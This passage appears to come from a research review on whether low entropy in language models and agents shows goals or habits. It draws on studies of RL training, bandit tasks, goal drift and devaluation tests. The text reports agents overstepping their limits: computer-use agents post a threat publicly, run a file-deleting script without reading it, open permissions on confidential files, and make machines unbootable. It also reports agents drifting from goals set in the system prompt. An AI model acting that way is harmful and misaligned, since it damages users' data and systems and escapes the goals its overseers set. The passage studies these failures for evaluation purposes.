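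This bias exists only because language models are already highly predictable. Before reinforcement learning, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model gave one token a probability of at least 0.99 at 63% of the positions in its responses. After 360 steps of training on school math problems, this share rose to 86%. When Park and colleagues started from a model with random weights, which gives every token a similar probability, random rewards left its entropy roughly constant.

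When Chen and colleagues turned clipping off, entropy rose under the same random rewards, and accuracy on a set of math problems often improved. Clipping, a stability setting, thus determined whether the model became more or less predictable. They conclude that entropy and performance have no fixed causal relationship, since entropy can fall while performance collapses and rise while it improves.

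Park and colleagues also found that the reward itself affects entropy. With the upper clipping limit turned off, entropy rose under random rewards but fell under rewards for correct answers. To estimate how much of a fall in entropy is due to the reward, a researcher could therefore train a second copy with random rewards and the same clipping, and count only the difference between the two. That difference still would not show whether the reward had produced a goal or a habit.

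Entropy can also change without affecting average success. Removing the upper limit during training raised the share of math problems that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved at least once in 32 attempts from 53.5% to 58.5%. The model found a wider range of solutions, but its average accuracy per attempt stayed at about 38%. High entropy is also not useful in itself. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of training runs, describes some that kept their entropy while their accuracy only fluctuated.

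### Preference training and familiar text

Developers also train models on human preferences by having people compare responses and making the preferred kind more likely. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites a finding by Zhang and colleagues that, even among equally correct responses, raters tend to favor those to which a base model (one trained only to predict text) assigns a higher probability. This tendency is called typicality bias.

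A short calculation shows how it narrows a model's output. Suppose the raters' score for a response y is its quality plus α · log p(y), where p(y) is its probability under the base model. Training typically maximizes the score minus a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the base model. The best policy is then

π(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(quality(y)/β)

Suppose three equally good responses have base probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, which gives an entropy of 1.03 nats. If α equals β, training squares the probabilities and rescales them to 66%, 24% and 11%, and the entropy falls to 0.85. If α is four times β, the first response reaches 92% and the entropy falls to 0.31, even though that response is no better than the other two.

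Measurements of real models also show that training can reduce entropy. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu, which compared training stages and found that training models to imitate example responses preserved diversity, while training them on preferences reduced it. After preference training, all of a model's sampled answers had the same meaning for 40–79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Some of that agreement is desirable, because a factual question may have only one right answer. Training also doesn't always reduce diversity. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that imitation training can leave a model too varied or not varied enough, depending on the model and the data.

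*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) offers a partial test of whether preference training gives a model the goal of writing familiar text. Post-training made models' own writing more predictable but barely changed how much they favored predictable writing as judges. A model with that goal would presumably favor familiar text more in both roles, so low entropy in its writing alone looks more like a habit.

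Researchers can sometimes trace a model's habit to particular training documents. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced a stock pattern in AI fiction, the name Elias paired with a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in one open model's training data. An observer who saw only the model's output might infer that it had a preference for lighthouses. Regularities can also appear when the options have no content, as in *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), where most models systematically preferred option C when given four completely empty options.

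### Training for low entropy alone

Some experiments made low entropy the training objective. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 7-billion-parameter models on 60,000 math and coding prompts without providing correct answers. One method directly adjusted the model to lower the entropy of each token in its own responses. Another used reinforcement learning, with lower entropy as the only reward. They compared both methods with GRPO and RLOO, two algorithms that reward verified answers.

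| Training | Uses correct answers | Average math score | Average coding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 24.9 | 22.3 |
| GRPO | Yes | 42.1 | 25.4 |
| RLOO | Yes | 43.9 | 27.5 |
| Direct entropy minimization | No | 40.2 | 22.8 |
| Reinforcement learning for low token entropy | No | 42.9 | 27.0 |

Rewarding predictability did about as well as rewarding correct answers. Other researchers found similar gains. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* reduced the entropy of the meanings of a Qwen math model's answers, rather than of their wording, and raised its accuracy from 33.7% to 51.6%. *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* reports substantial gains from one unlabeled example and about ten training steps.

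Agarwal and colleagues explain the gains by assuming that a capable model is more likely to be right when it is confident, so concentrating probability on its most likely answers turns many questions it usually gets right into ones it always gets right. Part of the improvement may be more superficial, since *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) notes that some Qwen math models started with scores at or near zero because they followed instructions poorly, which left room for a large gain. Agarwal and colleagues used a validation set to decide when to stop the reinforcement learning, so they did not train entirely without feedback.

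The method fails where confidence is a poor guide to correctness. Agarwal and colleagues saw no improvement on a task that involves reasoning about individual people's values, and smaller gains in math with a Llama model. Similarly, when Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder competition problems using clipped random rewards, which also lower entropy, its accuracy fluctuated without improving much.

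Suppose a model answers ten yes/no questions, giving the right answer 60% of the time on seven of them and 40% of the time on the other three. If training makes it always give the answer it already gives most often on each question, its accuracy rises from 54% to 70%, and its within-situation entropy falls from 0.67 nats to zero on every question, including the three it now always gets wrong. Under the method of Hägele and colleagues, all its remaining error would count as bias, even though the training specified no objective, right or wrong, beyond predictability.

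MEG is more accurate here. The model's score for the goal of answering correctly rises from 0.003 to 0.08 nats because it is now right more often, while the ceiling that entropy sets on the score rises from 0.02 to 0.69 nats. The goal of answering correctly therefore explains only a small part of the model's new predictability.

### RAGEN-2 and template collapse

In *RAGEN-2* (April 2026), Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train language-model agents on tasks such as Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The agents' reasoning often drifted towards stock phrases that would fit any puzzle. Entropy did not reveal this, because the wording still varied from one attempt to the next.

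They define X as everything in the model's context just before it reasons, including earlier observations, actions and reasoning. Z is the reasoning it then writes, excluding the action that follows. The entropy identity splits how much the reasoning varies overall, H(Z), into how much it varies for a given input, H(Z|X), and how much it depends on the input, I(X;Z). Each of these two terms can be high or low, which gives four regimes. The last column describes a comparable mouse for each regime.

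| Regime | Variety within an input | Dependence on the input | Comparable mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse reasoning | High | High | Always reaches the cheese, by either of two equally short corridors |
| Compressed reasoning | Low | High | Always goes to the cheese by the same corridor |
| Template collapse | High | Low | Moves at random |
| Low-entropy collapse | Low | Low | Always goes left |

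"Template collapse" refers only to reasoning that ignores the input but has high entropy within each input. Reasoning that ignores the input and is nearly the same every time is called "low-entropy collapse" instead. Both consist of templates in the ordinary sense of the word, so within-input entropy alone doesn't show whether a model is using a template.

#### Estimating dependence on the input

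Calculating I(X;Z) exactly would require the probability of each piece of reasoning averaged over every possible input. Wang and colleagues approximate it with the inputs in a training batch. They take P inputs and several pieces of reasoning for each, and use the model to calculate how probable each piece would have been after every one of the P inputs. The estimate is the average of

log p(z | its own input) − log [ (1/P) Σⱼ p(z | xⱼ) ]

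In practice, they usually divide both terms by the number of tokens in z.

If the reasoning is a template, it is about equally probable after any input, so the two terms are nearly equal and the estimate is close to zero. If the reasoning fits only its own input, the difference is log P, or 2.08 nats for a batch of eight, which is the most dependence the method can measure.

They also use a simpler measure, how often a piece of reasoning is more probable after the input that produced it than after any other input. With 64 inputs, a pure template would pass this test by chance 1.56% of the time. In runs without a remedy, this measure fell well before task success did, while the entropy of the reasoning stayed high. The proportion of outputs in the required format was not a reliable warning either, since it could be close to 100% while the reasoning depended little on the input.

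#### Signal, noise and filtering

Wang and colleagues trace template collapse to a weak training signal. The agent attempts each puzzle several times, and the algorithm compares the rewards to compute each attempt's advantage. If every attempt earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the reward contributes nothing to the gradient. More generally, they prove that the reward's contribution to the gradient is at most proportional to the standard deviation of the rewards for that input.

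The training objective also penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point and gives it a bonus for high entropy. Wang and colleagues sorted inputs by the variance of their rewards and found that these two terms pushed the model with about the same strength at every level of variance, while the reward pushed harder as variance rose. The two terms therefore dominate on low-variance inputs. Because they apply to every input alike, they tend to erase differences in how the model responds to different inputs, and the entropy bonus can keep the wording varied while this happens.

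Wang and colleagues prove that if a share α of the model's reasoning comes from a fixed distribution that ignores the input, I(X;Z) falls to at most 1 − α of its former value. It can fall much further. For example, a perfect cheese-seeker that tossed a coin on half its trials would reach the cheese 75% of the time, but its situation dependence would fall from 0.69 nats to 0.13, well under half.

Their remedy is to skip the uninformative inputs. Before each update, they rank the inputs by reward variance and keep the highest-ranked ones until they account for a set share of the total variance, such as 90%. With the algorithm PPO and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, filtering raised the best success rate on Sokoban from 12.9% to 28.9%, and the average over four tasks from 67.6% to 74.5%. But with GRPO, filtering lowered success on FrozenLake, a game about crossing slippery ice, by 3 points.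 Filtering lost its advantage when the researchers made that game more random. They had expected this, because chance then caused most of the variance in rewards.

To test whether reward variance was responsible, they trained four agents on Sokoban, each using only one quarter of the inputs ranked by variance.

| Inputs used for training | Success rate | Dependence on the input | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
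| Highest variance | 21.1% | 0.95 | 2.02 |
| Second quarter | 19.5% | 0.93 | 1.53 |
| Third quarter | 10.7% | 0.81 | 1.41 |
| Lowest variance | 11.0% | 0.73 | 1.87 |

The agents in the first and last rows have similar entropies, but one succeeds almost twice as often as the other. Ranking the agents by entropy also puts the last (11.0% success) above the second (19.5%). Ranking them by dependence on the input puts only the last two in the wrong order, and their success rates are almost equal. If these dependence figures are shares of reasoning matched to the right input, as in a related test in *RAGEN-2*, even the worst agent scored far above the 12.5% that a pure template would score with eight inputs, so its reasoning was only partly a template.

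#### What the correlations support

Wang and colleagues also compared the measures across runs with different amounts of filtering and different strengths of the entropy bonus and the penalty. The rank correlation with task success was +0.39 for their best mutual-information measure and between −0.11 and −0.14 for the entropy measures. Changing the bonus or the penalty mostly changed entropy and had little effect on dependence on the input. Mutual information is more useful than entropy for monitoring a training run.

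But a correlation of 0.39 leaves most of the variation in success unexplained. Some of the correlation may also come from the filter, which the researchers designed to improve both quantities. In one comparison, they kept every puzzle but trained on only half the attempts at each, those with the highest and lowest rewards. Success rose from 12.9% to 16.8%, but estimated dependence on the input fell from 0.83 to 0.20.

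*RAGEN-2* measures reasoning text and task performance, not goals. An agent can write stock reasoning and still choose its moves to suit the particular puzzle. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents kept performing well after their written reasoning had become formulaic. Reasoning that restates the position of every box before adding a stock plan would be easy to match to its puzzle, even if the agent ignored those details when choosing its moves. As with the mice that seek and flee the cheese, high dependence on the input does not show which outcome, if any, the agent is trying to bring about.

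An agent could also raise the estimate by repeating its previous steps within an episode. X includes the agent's own earlier reasoning and actions, so the agent could appear highly responsive to its input even if repeating them didn't help it solve the puzzle.

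## Experiments on repetition and pattern-copying in language-model agents

Training leaves habits in a model's weights, but a language-model agent can also form a habit within a single task. The text it reads before each action includes its own earlier actions, and language models tend to continue patterns in their text. An agent that forms a habit this way becomes more predictable as the task goes on, but so does an agent that is learning how to reach its goal.

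Researchers often study this with the multi-armed bandit, a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms. Each arm gives random rewards with a fixed average that the agent doesn't know. To maximize its total reward, the agent must divide its choices between exploring arms it knows little about and exploiting the arm with the highest average reward so far. A standard algorithm, upper confidence bound (UCB), scores each arm by its average reward plus a bonus that is larger for arms it has rarely tried, then picks the arm with the highest score.

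A good agent eventually picks the best arm almost every time, so its within-situation entropy falls towards zero. Entropy also falls towards zero for an agent that copies whichever action appears most often in its record. In ordinary play, the most frequent arm is usually also the one that has given the best rewards, so reward-seeking and copying predict the same choices.

### Copying the most frequent action

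Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, separated the two explanations by writing the record themselves. They gave Google's Gemma 2 models a bandit task with ten colored buttons. Each record began with two to ten random presses and their rewards, then repeated the last press up to 100 times. The researchers calculated the probability that the model would choose each button next. They counted a choice as "frequent" only if another button in the record had given better rewards.

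The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, strongly favored the repeated button. Its share of frequent choices reached 96%, and the entropy of its next action fell as the repetitions accumulated. The largest, with 27 billion parameters, made frequent choices only 14% of the time, and its entropy rose with repetition. An observer who took low entropy as a sign of a goal would have rated the small model as more goal-directed with each repetition, when it was giving up reward to copy its record. (The prompt told the models to maximize their reward but ended with "What do you predict next?", which a weak model might take as a request to continue the list.)

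The larger models had a different problem. They stopped exploring. Over 50 steps of ordinary play with ten buttons, the models with 9 and 27 billion parameters tried only 65% of the buttons on average, and few new ones after the first ten steps. When the researchers made the agents try every button once at the start, the largest model did almost as well as UCB. It could choose well once it had the information, so its early loss of variety looks more like poor exploration than the lack of a goal.

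Schmied and colleagues also asked the largest model to carry out UCB itself. Its reasoning identified the right button 87% of the time. When its reasoning was correct, it still chose that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it chose the best-scoring button among those it had already tried. In one transcript, it correctly gave the untried buttons an infinite score, then identified a button with a score of 1.47 as the highest.

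Reinforcement learning on bandit rewards partly corrected the copying. For records with at most ten repetitions, training cut the smallest model's choices of the most frequent button from 70% to 35%. Choices of the best button so far rose only from about 22% to 30%, while choices of buttons that were neither the most frequent nor the best so far rose from 8% to 35%. Some of those other choices may have been useful exploration. With many repetitions, the fine-tuned model still copied often and its entropy still dropped sharply.

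Agents can also copy actions that have just failed. When a command fails, the agent's software usually adds the command and the error message to the record and asks the model to continue. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, found that this made six small models more likely to repeat the command. Among four candidate commands, the probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it.

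To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgment that didn't indicate whether the command had worked. This splits the change in log probability in two:

total change = change after a neutral acknowledgment + further change from the error message

The first term, which measures the effect of having the command's text in the record, accounted for 83% of the total. Telling the models not to repeat the command didn't help, but replacing the command in the record with a description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect.

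Gumaan's models had at most 1.7 billion parameters, and the copying effect was weaker in the larger ones. But repetition is still a problem for agents that carry out long tasks. *DeLoop* (2026) reports that loops persist even when agents have summaries designed to preserve their past actions.

### Committing early to one option

In *Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering* (2024), Rahn, D'Oro and Bellemare had already observed Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from 2023, settling on one option too soon. The model usually committed to one of two buttons within a few steps, and its action entropy fell quickly, even when both buttons gave the same average reward. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes each token more random, barely changed this until the temperature was so high that the model stopped producing valid actions.

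Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, found similar behavior in DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5. Both arms of the bandit paid out 25% of the time, and each model did 200 runs of 100 choices. At the least random setting, the models chose one arm at least 80% of the time in 90–97% of runs. People in an earlier study divided their choices about evenly between the arms.

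The entropy of these choices depends on whether the observer pools the runs. At one setting, DeepSeek chose each arm 50% of the time overall, mostly because it favored one arm in some runs and the other arm in the rest. Suppose an agent sticks to the first arm in half its runs and the second in the other half. Its overall action entropy is 0.69 nats, but its entropy within each run is zero. If the observer counts the record of past choices as the situation, situation dependence is also 0.69 nats, as high as for the mouse that always goes to the cheese. Yet the agent is responding only to its own earlier choices. This kind of response can also inflate the estimate in *RAGEN-2*.

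The models lost nothing by sticking to one arm here, because both arms were equally rewarding. When one arm gave a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%, the models chose the better one 95–98% of the time at the least random setting. However, their initial bias happened to favor that arm, which they almost always tried first. Wang and colleagues also allowed only a one-token answer, which left no room for reasoning.

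Other features of the text can have a similar effect. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) found that informative names for the arms reduce exploration, which helps when the names match the rewards and does severe harm when they don't. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents could delegate work to one of two other agents in each of 50 rounds. They typically committed to one within the first few rounds and never reconsidered, and in many runs they had chosen the worse one.

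An agent may also repeat itself because it doesn't know how to explore. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) reports that reasoning models mentioned exploration in 92% of their reasoning traces, yet their proposals stayed close to what they had already tried. A stronger stated intention to explore was associated with more novel proposals only when the models had a tool that estimated uncertainty. This supports the paper's conclusion that the models lacked the ability to explore rather than the intention.

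### Bandit training that makes agents greedier

Training language models on bandit problems can raise their rewards while making premature commitment more common. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, trained Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on bandits with five arms or fewer. Some models learned by reinforcement from the bandit's rewards, some by reinforcement for matching the choices of the UCB algorithm, and some by imitating worked UCB calculations. The table gives results for the larger model over 64 episodes of 300 choices. "Greedy choices" went to the arm with the highest average reward so far, and an agent "abandoned" the best arm if it never chose that arm in the second half of an episode.

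| Agent | Average reward | Chose the best arm | Greedy choices | Abandoned the best arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model before bandit training | 0.79 | 63.1% | 65.4% | 0% |
| Reinforced by rewards | 1.01 | 79.8% | 91.7% | 4.7% |
| Imitated UCB calculations | 1.05 | 81.3% | 95.5% | 6.2% |
| Reinforced for matching UCB | 1.05 | 85.7% | 97.0% | 9.4% |
| UCB itself | 1.04 | 80.6% | 95.4% | 4.7% |
| Always greedy | 1.01 | 71.7% | 98.3% | 25.0% |

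The trained agents earned more and chose the best arm more often, but they also became more likely to choose it either almost always or very rarely in a given episode. The highest abandonment rate, 9.4%, represents six episodes, compared with three for UCB, so the difference could be due to chance.

The reasoning of the agent with that rate helps to explain why it gave up on good arms. In 98% of its reasoning traces, it used a formula that resembles UCB but has a different bonus:

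- UCB: C · √(log t / N)
- the agent's version: C · √(log(N + 1) / N)

Here t is the number of choices so far, N is the number of times the agent has tried the arm, and C is a constant. With C = 0.5, UCB gives an arm tried once a bonus of 0.99 at step 50 and 1.19 at step 300, so a neglected arm eventually gets another chance. The agent's version gives it 0.42 at both steps, so one unlucky reward can rule the arm out permanently. From its choices alone, this agent could look like one that copies its record, but its reasoning points to a fixed rule with a flaw in it. (It also made frequent arithmetic errors and didn't follow its formula strictly.)

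### Goal drift

In a bandit task, the best action never changes, so an agent can do well by repeating itself. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, created situations in which repetition would lead an agent away from its goal. They were studying goal drift, an agent's tendency to depart from its assigned goal over time.

Researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini as managers of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, which contains the agent's standing instructions, assigned a goal such as minimizing the emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Some stocks suited this goal and others suited a competing one, such as profit. The main drift score measures how far the share of the budget invested in suitable stocks falls below the share in an undisturbed run, so a fall from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2. A second score measures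 the agent's failure to sell stocks that no longer fit its goal.

In one test, the agents received emails and news articles that argued for the competing goal. They drifted very little if the system prompt stressed that the assigned goal was their only one. In a harder test, they had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to reducing emissions. Drift generally increased with the length of the profit phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted only slightly after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens. All of Claude's drift came from failing to sell.

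Arike and colleagues point out that an agent under pressure can stay on its goal just by copying its first responses. Steady, low-entropy behavior in the first test is therefore weak evidence that the goal is guiding each decision. The second test is more informative because the goal calls for actions unlike those in the record, so an agent following the goal would act differently from one copying its earlier actions.

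Two further experiments looked for the cause of the drift. In the first, the researchers replaced the profit phase with one long message that repeated a single token. This produced little drift in most cases, so distance from the instructions was probably not the main cause. In the second, they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies, tool calls and tool results with random strings. Drift increased with the number of random replies. This supports the idea that agents copy the pattern of their earlier responses, but it doesn't show that they adopted the profit goal, because an agent that copied the random strings couldn't trade at all, and the scoring counts that as maximum drift. The models that drifted most in the original test also tended to drift most in this one, but most of the correlations were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence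 only suggestive.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the tests with GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Under pressure alone, these models showed almost no drift over 30 steps. The researchers then had them take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted from its profit goal for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually recognized the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it, and GPT-5.1 was the only model to do so when the takeover followed a 32-step temporary goal.

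Some of this drift may be a reasonable response to unclear instructions. When models took over after a temporary goal, they usually invested new money correctly but kept the old holdings. GPT-5-mini recovered fully from GPT-4o-mini's drift under pressure only when the system prompt stated that the whole budget, including existing holdings, had to serve the goal. Obedience to the system prompt does not fully explain resistance to drift. Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt over a contradictory user message more often than any model except the two from OpenAI, yet it readily inherited drift.

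Menon and colleagues also tested whether models would copy their own earlier behavior. The researchers let each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then edited the system prompt to make lower emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, while the reasoning version of Claude and the GPT and Gemini models switched reliably. Mixed behavior was extremely rare, so nearly every run looked like determined pursuit of one goal. When a model didn't switch, an observer couldn't tell from its trades whether it was still trying to make a profit or was repeating its earlier behavior.

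The effect depends on the task. In a simulated emergency room, where the assigned goal was to put insured patients first, most models recovered after taking over from GPT-4o-mini. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue is less ambiguous than managing a portfolio. More capable models have since replaced all of these, but *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) still treats goal drift as a problem that is hard to detect in progress, because it builds up from actions that each seem plausible.

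### Blind goal-directedness

An agent can also follow its instructions too rigidly. Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, studied computer-use agents, which operate a desktop computer by controlling its mouse and keyboard. They define blind goal-directedness as "a bias to pursue goals regardless of feasibility, safety, reliability, or context". Their benchmark has 90 tasks, 30 for each of three patterns:

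- **Missing context:** the agent copies text from a file into a public comment, although the text is a violent threat.
- **Guessing:** the agent has to run a script that tidies a folder, finds two scripts, and runs one without reading it. The script deletes all the files.
- **Contradictory or impossible goals:** the user asks the agent to protect confidential files by letting everyone read and change them.

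Across nine models, the agents showed blind goal-directedness in 80.8% of tasks on average and fully carried out the undesired action in 41.3%. Rates of blind goal-directedness ranged from 63.3% for Claude Opus 4 to 95.5% for DeepSeek-R1, with GPT-5 at 85.5%. Some small models did little damage only because they often failed to complete the undesired action. Llama-3.2-11B, for example, showed blind goal-directedness in 88.8% of tasks but completed the undesired action in 17.7%.

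Another model, o4-mini, judged each run. It read the agent's reasoning and actions, a text description of the screen at each step, and a note about what to look for in that task. On 48 runs by GPT-4.1, its verdicts matched the majority view of three of the researchers 93.75% of the time. It flagged every case of blind goal-directedness they had identified, and about 9% of its flags were false alarms. The researchers did not check its accuracy on the other agents, one of which was o4-mini itself. They also refined the tasks through pilot runs until the tasks reliably produced the behavior, so 80.8% is not an estimate of how often the behavior occurs in everyday use.

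Whether this behavior is an excess of goal-directedness depends on which goal the observer means. In the file-protection task, the user asks for security but specifies open permissions, which defeat it. An agent that opens the permissions is highly directed towards the literal instruction but fails to do what the user evidently wanted. By James's standard, it resembles the iron filings, because it sticks to the same means even when that means defeats the end. In one run, o4-mini wrote that the setting was insecure and named a safer one, then applied the insecure one anyway.

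Excess better describes the agents' behavior in another task, in which the user asks for a 20,000-gigabyte partition on a 54-gigabyte disk. When the graphical tool failed, some agents tried a series of powerful terminal commands, which sometimes left the machine unable to start. They kept pursuing the same end by different means, as Braithwaite and Nagel would expect of a goal-directed system. But in the script task, reading the two files first would have served both the literal instruction and the user's wishes, so an agent that ran one without checking failed to respond to the situation, whichever of the two it was pursuing.

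In most of the examples Shayegani and colleagues describe, the agent ignores something it could have taken into account. When the researchers told the agents to pause before each step and consider the context, the rate fell from 63.3% to 21.1% for Claude Opus 4 and from 84.4% to 44.4% for GPT-4.1. This suggests that the agents are often able to notice what they ignore but don't check for it.

The benchmark contains only tasks with something to avoid, so an agent that refused every request would get a perfect score while being just as unresponsive as one that always complied. Measuring responsiveness would require safe versions of the same tasks. For example, the file could contain a threat in half the trials and a friendly message in the rest. An agent that always posts the text would have zero action entropy and zero situation dependence, while one that posts only the friendly message would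 have 0.69 nats of both.

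## Intervention tests that separate habits from goals

An agent that posts every file it receives and an agent that reads each file first behave identically as long as all the files are harmless. The simplest case is a mouse whose cheese always lies to its left. Over 100 trials, a mouse that wants the cheese and a mouse that always turns left both go left 100 times. Their within-situation entropy is zero, and MEG gives both a score of 0.69 nats for getting the cheese. Orseau and colleagues' comparison of a goal with a rule can't distinguish them either. The rule needs only one table entry because there is only one situation, so describing the moves takes 4.6 nats under both hypotheses.

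Moving the cheese to the right distinguishes a mouse that wants the cheese from one that always turns left. If each mouse follows its own policy on 95% of trials, seeing a mouse go right multiplies the odds that it wants the cheese by 19, and seeing it go left divides them by 19.

Even so, a mouse with a reflex to turn towards the smell of cheese would follow the smell to the right as reliably as a mouse that wants the cheese. An experimenter can distinguish the two by changing how much the mouse values the outcome while keeping the cue and the available action the same.

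### Outcome devaluation

The psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson did this with rats in 1981. The rats pressed a lever to earn one kind of food pellet and received another kind for free, whatever they did. Adams and Dickinson then taught each rat to dislike one of the two kinds by giving it lithium chloride, which causes nausea, after it ate that kind. When the rats could press the lever again, those that had come to dislike the earned pellets pressed less than those that had come to dislike the free ones. Both groups had been ill, so illness alone can't explain the difference.

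The lever produced no pellets during this test. If it had, even a rat acting from habit could have learned from a few presses that pressing now led to something unpleasant. A rat that presses less from the start has to combine two things it learned separately: that pressing brings this pellet and that the pellet is now bad.

Adams reported in 1982 that rats pressed the lever less after devaluation if they had made 100 rewarded presses in training, but not if they had made 500. The extra practice seems to have turned a goal-directed action into a habit.

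Low entropy can be misleading in such a test because a rat acting from habit can behave more predictably than a goal-directed one. Suppose one rat of each kind chooses the left of two levers 95% of the time, which gives a within-situation entropy of 0.20 nats. After the left lever's food loses its value, the goal-directed rat might choose between the levers at random, raising its entropy to 0.69 nats, while the habitual rat stays at 0.20.

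Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, compare how model-based and model-free agents adapt to change, which could explain the difference. A model-based agent uses its model to work out the value of an action when it needs to choose. A model-free agent can store just the value of the action, Q, and adjust it after each attempt:

Q ← Q + η(R − Q)

Here R is the reward and η is the learning rate. If a pellet is worth 1 and pressing always produces one, both agents value pressing at 1. When the pellet's worth drops to 0, a model-based agent that knows this immediately values pressing at 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, the model-free agent has to press seven times before its stored value falls below a half. (Its value also falls when the lever stops producing pellets, which is why experimenters need a comparison group whose food is still good.)

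In a related test, called contingency degradation, the food keeps its value but the action stops causing it. The experimenter starts giving out pellets just as often when the rat does nothing. The effect of pressing is

ΔP = P(food | press) − P(food | no press)

If a rat's press produces food with probability 0.05, and food then becomes just as likely when the rat does nothing, the difference between the two probabilities, ΔP, falls from 0.05 to zero. A rat that presses to get food no longer has a reason to press, although food still follows a press as often as before. Arghal and colleagues made a similar change for a language-model agent when they removed the locked door, which left its key useless.

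A system can pass one kind of intervention test and fail another. Carvalho and colleagues describe agents that store which situations usually follow from the current one, separately from how rewarding those situations are. Such an agent could adjust immediately when an outcome loses its value, but it would have to relearn its predictions if the effects of its actions changed.

### A devaluation experiment for AI agents

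In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) set out a devaluation experiment for AI agents. They start from a study by Gillan and colleagues, in which patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder kept responding for worthless outcomes more often than healthy people did. This could mean that the patients' habits are too strong, or that their goals have too little control over their behavior. The patients also knew less about which outcome each response produced, which fits the second explanation.

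In the proposed experiment, researchers reward an agent for responding to cues. They train one copy briefly and an identical copy at length. They then make an outcome worthless, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent. The test gives no feedback, so the agent can't learn from it. The two explanations predict different results:

| Measurement | Habits are too strong | Goals have too little control |
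|---|---|---|
| Keeps responding for the worthless outcome | Only after long training | After brief and long training alike |
| Knows which outcome each response earns | Yes | Not well |
| When researchers silence the pathway from cue to response | Stops | Continues |

Schulz and Scheuber have not run this experiment. They would rely most on the last row, because an agent can solve such simple tasks in many ways and its behavior alone is weak evidence of which one it uses. Language models are also trained on text about habits, so a model might keep responding after long training because that text describes people doing so. To check for this, they would give an untrained copy a written description of the same training history. If that copy also kept responding, the description alone would be enough to produce the effect.

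Researchers must find the pathway before they can silence it, which may be hard in a language model. When Arghal and colleagues replaced activations in a single layer, their agent's chosen move never changed. Long training also may not produce habits reliably. Schulz and Scheuber cite five failed attempts by de Wit and colleagues to create habits in healthy people by overtraining them.

### What a failed test shows

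A system that keeps acting for a worthless outcome may have a habit, or it may not have learned that the outcome is worthless. Experimenters can check whether rats have learned this by offering them the devalued food pellets and seeing if they eat them. The system may also never have known which action earned which outcome, or it may have a different goal. A mouse that wants to be on the left will keep going left after the cheese loses its value, so a failed test is evidence against the goal the experimenter had in mind, but not against every goal.

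These possibilities weaken the evidence considerably. Suppose a goal-directed system stops in 90% of tests and a habitual one in 10%. If a system continues, the evidence favors habit by 9 to 1. But if a goal-directed system detects the devaluation only half the time, and always continues when it doesn't, the ratio drops to about 1.6 to 1. The same uncertainty affects Menon and colleagues' finding that some models kept trading for profit after an edit to the system prompt changed their goal. The models may have been repeating their earlier behavior, or they may not have detected the edit.

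Passing the test doesn't prove that a system has a goal either. A device could pass by following the rule "press if the pellet is good, otherwise don't". Under Bennett's unity condition, this explanation is less attractive if the system also adapts to new outcomes and new ways of obtaining them.

### Systems that would adapt to different consequences

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world in a different way. The test is to change how the world works, let the system find out, and compare its policy before and after.

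They illustrate it with a mouse on the middle square of a row of three. The mouse steps left or right, but the squares are icy. It moves in the direction it chose with probability p, and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability q and on the left the rest of the time. A mouse that steps right therefore gets the cheese with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

| p | q | Chance of cheese if it steps right | Chance if it steps left | Best step |
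|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Either |

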